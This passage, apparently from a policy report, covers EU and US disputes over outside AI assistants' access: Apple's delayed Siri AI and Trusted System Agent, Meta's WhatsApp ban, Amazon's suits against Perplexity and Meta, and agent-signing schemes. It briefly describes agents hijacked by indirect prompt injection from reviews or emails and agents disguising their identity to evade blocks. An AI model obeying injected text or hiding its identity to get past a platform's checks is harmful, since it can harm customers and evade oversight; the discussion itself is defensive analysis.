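The most public dispute over run-time control concerns Apple. On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, and announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that autumn's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) lists what EU users would miss, including an app for returning to earlier conversations, new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera. Apple Watches in the EU would not get Siri AI either, because they rely on the iPhone for it.

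Macs and the Vision Pro headset would get Siri AI in the EU. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains that the DMA's gatekeeper rules don't cover those devices' operating systems, so Apple can keep Siri AI's access to itself there. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's security argument rather hollow, since Siri AI would launch on Macs, which give outside software far more freedom than iPhones do. The criticism is partly fair, because Apple accepts the general risk of AI assistants on Macs, but launching Siri AI there doesn't require it to give rivals the same access to the user's data.

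Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told the French site Numerama that Siri AI builds a "semantic index" of the user's communications and data so it can find things by meaning. According to Pixel Envy's account of the interview, he warned that an outside company could read every message or delete photos without the user's knowledge. Apple says in its statement that EU regulators would require it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to the phone, without essential protections, as soon as Siri AI was available.

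The fear that EU law would force Apple to admit every assistant to the iPhone unchecked had more basis in June, when the Commission's draft for Android was the best guide to its thinking. That draft had no certification programme. The July decision added one, and Apple could reasonably ask for similar conditions on the iPhone, so the fear is no longer plausible.

Apple had offered an alternative, the Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between outside assistants and the iPhone. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the software gradually over 18 months. It says the Commission refused this and every other proposal.

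The Commission gives a different account. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a compliant solution. eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* (2026) quotes him comparing this to a driver asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* also says that Apple "did not develop a concrete proposal for interoperability" that would comply, and that an exemption would be illegal and might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

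The length of the delay mattered because people get used to an assistant. If Siri AI had launched in September 2026 and the intermediary had taken another 18 months, rivals would have waited until March 2028 for full access. A Commission official told the Financial Times that the delay would be two years or more, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). The official also said that contact about the Trusted System Agent had been limited and that Apple had described only the general idea.

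Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, disputes this. He says Apple sent a team including engineers to Brussels the previous winter to ask whether the Trusted System Agent would comply if Apple built it. The answer was, in effect, that Apple should build it first and wait for competitors' opinions. Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on a system for one region and then learn that it was useless.

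Both accounts could be largely true. Engineers can present a general idea in detail and still leave out what a regulator needs, such as which data a rival would receive and how quickly. Article 8(3) of the DMA also lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to assess measures it "intends to implement", although the Commission can decline. Neither Apple's statement nor the Commission's page mentions such a request. If Apple made one and the Commission declined, Apple's complaint would be much stronger.

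Apple also has a point about timing. The Commission gave Google until August 2027, more than a year after its decision, to open most of the Android functions, and Gemini keeps using them in the meantime. Google's head start is therefore almost as long as the one Apple wanted. The legal difference is that Google had already launched its features and the Commission set the timetable after a public consultation, while Apple wanted permission before launching, on its own timetable. Daring Fireball describes Google as asking for forgiveness and Apple as asking for permission. A company that compared the two results would conclude that it is better to launch first, which conflicts with the law's aim of preventing entrenchment.

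### The talks in late 2026

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on 30 June. Both sides called the talk constructive, but neither said what they had agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*).

In June Apple accused the regulators of refusing to engage constructively. Schwuchow (2026) reported in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* that by 13 October Apple stated in the small print of its product announcements that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. Apple announced its HomeView home display that day but is not selling it in the EU.

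mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported on 2 November that a German journalist had heard at an Apple event that the situation was more optimistic than the small print suggested. The article credits the August understanding about app stores for the improvement. It expects an EU launch with an update in spring 2027, but that date is its author's guess. Apple announced more languages for Siri AI in late October and began selling HomeView on 13 November, without announcing a date for EU iPhones. The two sides have published no agreement and no technical design.

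### What is known about the Trusted System Agent

Apple has said publicly that the Trusted System Agent would be an intermediary on devices in the EU, giving outside assistants access to "the same features and capabilities as Siri AI". Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) adds that Apple's EU proposal would have protected privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because ChatGPT would not have the same capabilities as Siri AI if it received only a few results while Siri AI could search the whole index.

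Apple hasn't said whether a rival would see the user's data. The rival's assistant could send the intermediary a request such as "find the flight number" and get back only the number, or the intermediary could pass the user's emails to the rival's model. The first method protects more data but makes the rival depend on how well Apple's software searches.

It is also unclear whether the intermediary would contain a language model. A plain program that checks requests against rules, like the interpreter in CaMeL, won't follow instructions written in an email. A language model could interpret vaguer requests, but an attacker might hijack it and reach every assistant that depends on it.

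Siri AI already has its own coordinating layer. According to 9to5Mac, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, described a System Orchestrator that decides whether the phone can handle a request or a larger model on Apple's servers should. Outside developers have nothing comparable. At a question-and-answer session Apple held for developers, one pointed out that an app can't directly trigger actions in other apps, because Siri and Apple's Shortcuts tool coordinate them. Apple may have meant to build the Trusted System Agent from these parts, but it hasn't said so.

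Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported in March that Apple was separately planning to let assistants other than ChatGPT work through Siri in iOS 27. That would give users more choice, but Siri would still control the conversation whenever it received the request first. A rival that can answer questions through Siri also may not be able to take actions, such as moving a meeting.

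### When an intermediary is neutral

An intermediary can protect users from every assistant equally, or it can be a checkpoint that only Apple's competitors have to pass. The simplest test is whether Siri AI goes through it too. If Siri AI has to use the intermediary to read the index, as ChatGPT does, unnecessary delays and prompts make Siri AI worse as well, so Apple has a reason to remove them. Apple loses nothing from them if Siri AI reads the index directly. Sharing one path would also protect users when an attacker hijacks Siri AI, and Gemini's record shows that a platform owner's assistant needs this protection as much as any other.

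Even a shared path can have rules that favor one product. Apple processes Siri AI's harder requests in Private Cloud Compute, a server system that, according to Federighi, stores no requests and lets outside researchers verify this. Apple might allow personal data to leave the phone only for servers of that kind. The rule would protect users, and Siri AI would comply from the first day. It would be neutral if Apple published exact requirements, gave rivals time to meet them and let an independent party check whether they had. If only Apple's own servers could ever qualify, the rule would effectively ban rivals.

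Apple would have to write the intermediary's code, because it controls the operating system, but it doesn't have to be the only judge of the rules. The Commission could approve them after a public consultation, as it intends to review Google's certification terms, and a body that Apple doesn't appoint could hear complaints. The intermediary's records would help show whether the rules are fair. If examiners gave Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 1,000 test errands, and the intermediary refused 10 of Siri AI's requests and 80 of ChatGPT's, Apple would have to explain the difference. ChatGPT might have asked for more data than it needed, or the rules might favor Siri AI.

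An intermediary could also see what a competitor's customers ask for. Article 6(2) of the DMA forbids a gatekeeper from using such non-public data to compete with the businesses that depend on its platform, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. It would be better if the intermediary worked entirely on the phone and sent nothing about these requests to Apple.

### Withholding a feature as a way to comply

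A gatekeeper can lawfully meet a duty of equal treatment by not launching a product. According to the Commission's page, the gatekeeper alone decides whether to launch, and the DMA only requires that the launch comply. But Apple can rely on this only for functions it withholds from everyone, such as the semantic index. It must still share functions that the older Siri uses on EU iPhones, and Article 13(6) forbids it to degrade its platform for users who choose a competitor.

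As a result, European iPhone owners have an older assistant. Apple also postponed its first Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 and released them months later, and live translation through AirPods reached the EU in December 2025, about three months after other regions. Markeviciute (2026) argues in an opinion piece for Euronews that a growing number of companies delay or withhold features in the EU, and asks what measurable benefit consumers and founders have received in return. The question is reasonable, though delays are much easier to count than the products that open platforms make possible.

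Developers are also affected. In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, a developer in the EU, Noel133708, asked Apple how to test an app with Siri AI for customers outside the EU. An Apple engineer referred the developer to the page for interoperability requests. A small European company may therefore have to release an app in the US without first testing its Siri functions on an iPhone at home.

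The result is better for competition than the 18-month plan but worse than shared access. OpenAI doesn't have to compete on EU iPhones with a Siri that can read everything while ChatGPT can't. But ChatGPT doesn't get that access either, and an iPhone owner who wants a deeply integrated assistant can buy an Android phone with Gemini. In that case, the rule moves a customer from one gatekeeper to the other without helping a start-up.

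Withholding the features keeps the semantic index away from attackers and careless providers while the protections are immature. It also puts pressure on the regulator. The Financial Times reported that Commission officials received hundreds of emails from people who blamed Brussels for the missing features. Apple can wait because most of these people will keep their iPhones, but a small assistant company that needs access to those phones may run out of money while it waits.

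## Messaging services and shops that refuse outside agents

Meta decides whether ChatGPT may answer people on WhatsApp, and Amazon decides whether Muse may shop at Amazon. Google and Apple don't make either decision. Both Meta and Amazon also have their own AI assistants. The DMA's duty to open a platform covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so it doesn't settle these disputes. In Europe, the WhatsApp dispute has become an abuse-of-dominance case. In the US, Amazon has relied on a law against computer hacking, so far without success.

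### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

Companies can connect their own computers to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. A travel agent, for example, can use it to answer customers' questions. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke used it to appear in WhatsApp as contacts people could message. Such an assistant can read the messages people send it but not their other chats, so it has far less access than one that can search a whole phone.

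The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) describes new terms, announced by Meta on 15 October 2025, that effectively banned general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on the service. Travel agents and other ordinary businesses could stay. Access therefore depended on what a company sold, regardless of how safe its software was, so even a thoroughly tested general-purpose assistant was excluded.

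Meta's main reasons weren't about safety either. Meta argued that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp to reach users and that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. It also objected to letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that many European businesses pay for, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The technical argument is plausible, since people exchange many more messages with a chatbot than with an airline, but Meta could have dealt with that by limiting the number of messages for every business.

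Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* reports that the authority added the new terms to that investigation in November 2025 and began work on a temporary order, which it issued in December. The European Commission opened its own case the same month for the rest of the European Economic Area.

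The Commission sent Meta its first objections on 9 February 2026. On 4 March Meta said it would readmit rival assistants for a fee. In April the European Commission (2026) replied with further objections. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, later called the fee too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no figure in public. Even a small fee per message would be a problem for a chatbot. At a hypothetical three cents a reply, a user who received 30 replies a day would cost the chatbot's provider €27 a month, which is more than many people pay for a subscription.

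On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says the fee was "in practice equivalent" to the ban. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest, and Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October, with the main investigation still open.

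### How abuse-of-dominance law works

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. The Commission has to define a market and show that the company dominates it and that its conduct is abusive. It doesn't have to do this under the DMA, which fixes gatekeepers' duties in advance. Article 102 can apply to any dominant company and to conduct nobody foresaw, but a case usually takes years.

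Interim measures are meant to protect competition during those years. According to *A rare show of force*, a commentary by the law firm Houthoff, the Commission needs to establish an infringement only at first sight, but it must also show an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has seldom used this power. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said that the last time was in 2019, and that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January, without building anything new. A temporary order to open Android's screen automation would have been much harder to justify, because Google would have had to design new access and protections before anyone knew whether it had broken the law.

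A dominant company doesn't normally have to share its property with competitors. In *Bronner*, a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, the EU's Court of Justice required such sharing only where access was indispensable, meaning that the competitor had no real alternative. AI companies would struggle to prove that access to WhatsApp is indispensable, because they can also reach users through their own apps and websites.

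The court relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using apps on a car's display. Google had refused to admit an Italian app for finding and booking charging points. The court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for other companies to use. Wolters Kluwer thinks WhatsApp's business interface is such a platform, and the Commission called it infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". A shop's website is different, because the shop built it for customers, not for other companies' software. Someone who wanted to force a dominant European shop to admit shopping agents would probably face the stricter test from 1998.

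The Android Auto judgment also allows a dominant company to refuse access if admitting the app would compromise the integrity of the platform "or the security of its use". The company has to prove this from the properties of the app, so a general distrust of outsiders isn't enough. The wording is still broader than the DMA's exception, which mentions only integrity. A company might therefore find it easier to defend vetting agents under ordinary competition law than under the DMA.

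The court also allowed a dominant company some time to develop access and an appropriate payment for it, whereas access under Article 6(7) of the DMA must be free. Meta might therefore eventually be able to charge AI companies a reasonable amount. The security defence hasn't yet been tested. Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes, but she wasn't rejecting evidence that a particular chatbot was dangerous.

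### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that runs on the user's computer. If the user asks the agent to find a kettle on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon's servers receive a request from the customer's browser, and the customer may be logged in.

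According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop sending AI agents to shop on its site, and Perplexity agreed but began again with Comet. Amazon then sent a formal demand, which Perplexity called "bullying", and sued in November 2025.

Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whose permission a shopping agent needs. Perplexity says that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may buy a kettle may also choose the tool for buying it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Both positions have some force. A customer doesn't need a shop's consent to use a screen reader, but a screen reader doesn't send pictures of the customer's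 account to another company or choose what to buy.

Amazon and Perplexity also disagree about whether Comet should identify its agent. A browser sends each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies its software. Comet's string didn't show when the agent was active. Amazon wanted it to, partly so that it could block the agent. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon had blocked the agent.

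Amazon's evidence on security was thin. Its expert listed several risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said that it had since dealt with the risks and that the expert hadn't been able to reproduce them fully. Even so, an agent that reads a product page while logged in to a customer's account is exposed to indirect prompt injection in the same way as one that reads email, because the page contains text by sellers and reviewers.

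The lawsuit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law against accessing a computer without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the user blocked by the platform* (2026) describes the precedent that favoured Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' social media contacts in one place. The users had willingly shared their passwords, but the court held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access.

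In March 2026 the district court accepted that argument for the time being. It found that Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's protected systems, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. The judge called it a close decision. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it could take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The Ninth Circuit then set the order aside on 4 August.

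Smith (2026) wrote the opinion for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. He reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that Comet's agent is a tool, not a person. He therefore asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon's computers. On the evidence so far, it had not, because its servers communicated only with the customer's computer, and the customer accessed Amazon with the agent's help. Smith noted that the court had assumed access in the Power Ventures case without discussing it. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime.

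He kept the ruling narrow. It concerns the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and a similar California law, and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions on other grounds. He added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. The complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its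 own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did contact its shop directly, the August ruling will help Perplexity much less.

### Amazon blocks Muse as well

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. That would limit what a hijacked Muse could reveal, but wouldn't stop it from placing a bad order while logged in.

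Amazon's third complaint is that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. This is mostly a commercial concern. Amazon also sells advertising on those pages, and agents that skip them make that advertising less valuable.

The August ruling may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity. Comet works through the customer's own computer, but Muse works in a virtual machine that Meta provides. If Meta's machines contact Amazon directly, Amazon could argue that Meta itself gains access to its servers. The court's reasoning suggests that an agent's legality could depend on where its browser runs, which would be strange because the customer receives the same product either way.

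### No general duty to admit agents in the US

In its August ruling, the court refused to treat Comet's visits to Amazon as hacking, but it did not give Comet a right to make them. Amazon may still keep its terms, try to detect the agent and turn it away.

American competition law doesn't generally provide such a right either. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist is usually free to choose whom it deals with. A 1985 case about ski passes in Aspen established a narrow exception for some monopolists that end a profitable cooperation to harm a competitor. In 2021 a federal judge applied these principles to Facebook and found that its general policy of denying competing apps access to its interfaces was lawful. An American version of the WhatsApp case would therefore start from a much weaker position than the European one.

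A shop that refuses outside agents can also decide later to admit them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, asks whether the large platforms will agree on rules for agents and on how payments will work. Without a legal duty to admit agents, shops will most likely do so by contract, and Meta will get a contract more easily than a start-up with three employees.

### A signed request, step by step

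A service or shop can vet agents only if it can tell them apart. WhatsApp can already do this, because each company that uses its business interface registers an account. A shop's website usually receives only a customer's login and a user-agent string, and any program can send any string. A fraudulent agent could identify itself as ChatGPT or as an ordinary copy of Chrome.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem. One proposed internet standard, Web Bot Auth, which engineers from Cloudflare and Google have helped to draft, works like this when an agent visits a shop to buy a train ticket:

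1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent asks the shop for a page. The provider's software adds the address of the public key, the time, an expiry time and a signature, which it computes with the private key from these details and the name of the shop's website.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. If somebody has altered the details or signed with another key, the check fails.
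4. The shop looks up the provider in its own rules and admits the agent, limits it or turns it away.

OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way since 2025. A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the provider's private key. It doesn't prove which customer the agent is working for, that the customer asked for a train ticket, or that the agent is behaving well. If a malicious review hijacks the agent, the provider's software will still put valid signatures on the harmful requests.

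The method suits agents that run on their provider's servers. Comet runs on the customer's computer, so storing Perplexity's private key there would be unsafe because someone could extract it and sign their own requests. Perplexity's servers would have to sign each request or issue keys that expire quickly.

Anyone can publish a key, so the standard has no central list of accepted agents. Many websites let a company that filters their traffic decide which agents to accept. Cloudflare, the largest of these companies, keeps its own list of signed agents, which a website can override. A small shop that never looks at the settings in effect lets Cloudflare decide which agents can use its site.

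### A payment network's scheme

Card networks can add a link to a particular customer and payment, which a signature lacks. Visa announced its Intelligent Commerce programme in April 2025 and its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on the same kind of signatures, in October 2025.

An agent's provider first applies to Visa, which checks it and adds its public key to a Visa directory. The customer then adds a card to the agent, and Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for that agent. To buy a ticket, the customer approves an instruction such as "a train to Brussels on Friday, up to €60", for example with a fingerprint.

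The agent signs its request to the shop. The signature shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay, applies to one page of one shop, and expires within minutes. It also includes a number that the shop should accept only once, so a thief can't reuse a copied request. At the checkout, the agent can send payment details and information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer. The shop checks the signature against Visa's directory. Visa can compare the payment with the customer's instruction, and the customer's bank approves or declines the payment.

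| What the shop receives | Which agent it is | Which customer it acts for | What the customer authorised | Who decides which agents to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if the agent is honest | No | No | The shop |
| Signed request (Web Bot Auth) | Yes | No | No | The shop, or the company that filters its traffic |
| Visa's scheme | Yes | Yes, if the agent sends those details | The payment, within the limits set | Visa for its directory, then the shop |

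None of them shows that the agent will behave well. Visa's scheme could stop an agent from spending €300 when the customer had approved €60. It couldn't detect that a €58 ticket was a bad choice, that the agent had picked the train company that pays the agent's provider a commission, or that a scammer had told the customer what to approve. It also covers only payments, so it wouldn't prevent an agent from reading years of old orders while logged in to the customer's account.

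Visa has different incentives from Google or Amazon. It earns money when people pay by card, so it benefits from admitting agents that shop a lot, which tempts it to be too lenient. Fraud gives it a reason to be careful, though banks and shops bear much of the cost of disputed payments. An agent that Visa rejects can try Mastercard, which has a similar programme. In open banking, by contrast, a public regulator controls the list of firms whose certificates banks must recognise.

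That difference affects whether agents will identify themselves. A bank can't turn away an authorised payment firm just because it competes with the bank, so the firm loses nothing by presenting its certificate. Amazon can turn away any agent it recognises, which gave Perplexity a commercial reason to let Comet pass as an ordinary browser. A fraudster has the same reason. If shops block every agent that identifies itself, most of the agents still using them will be ones that hide their identity.
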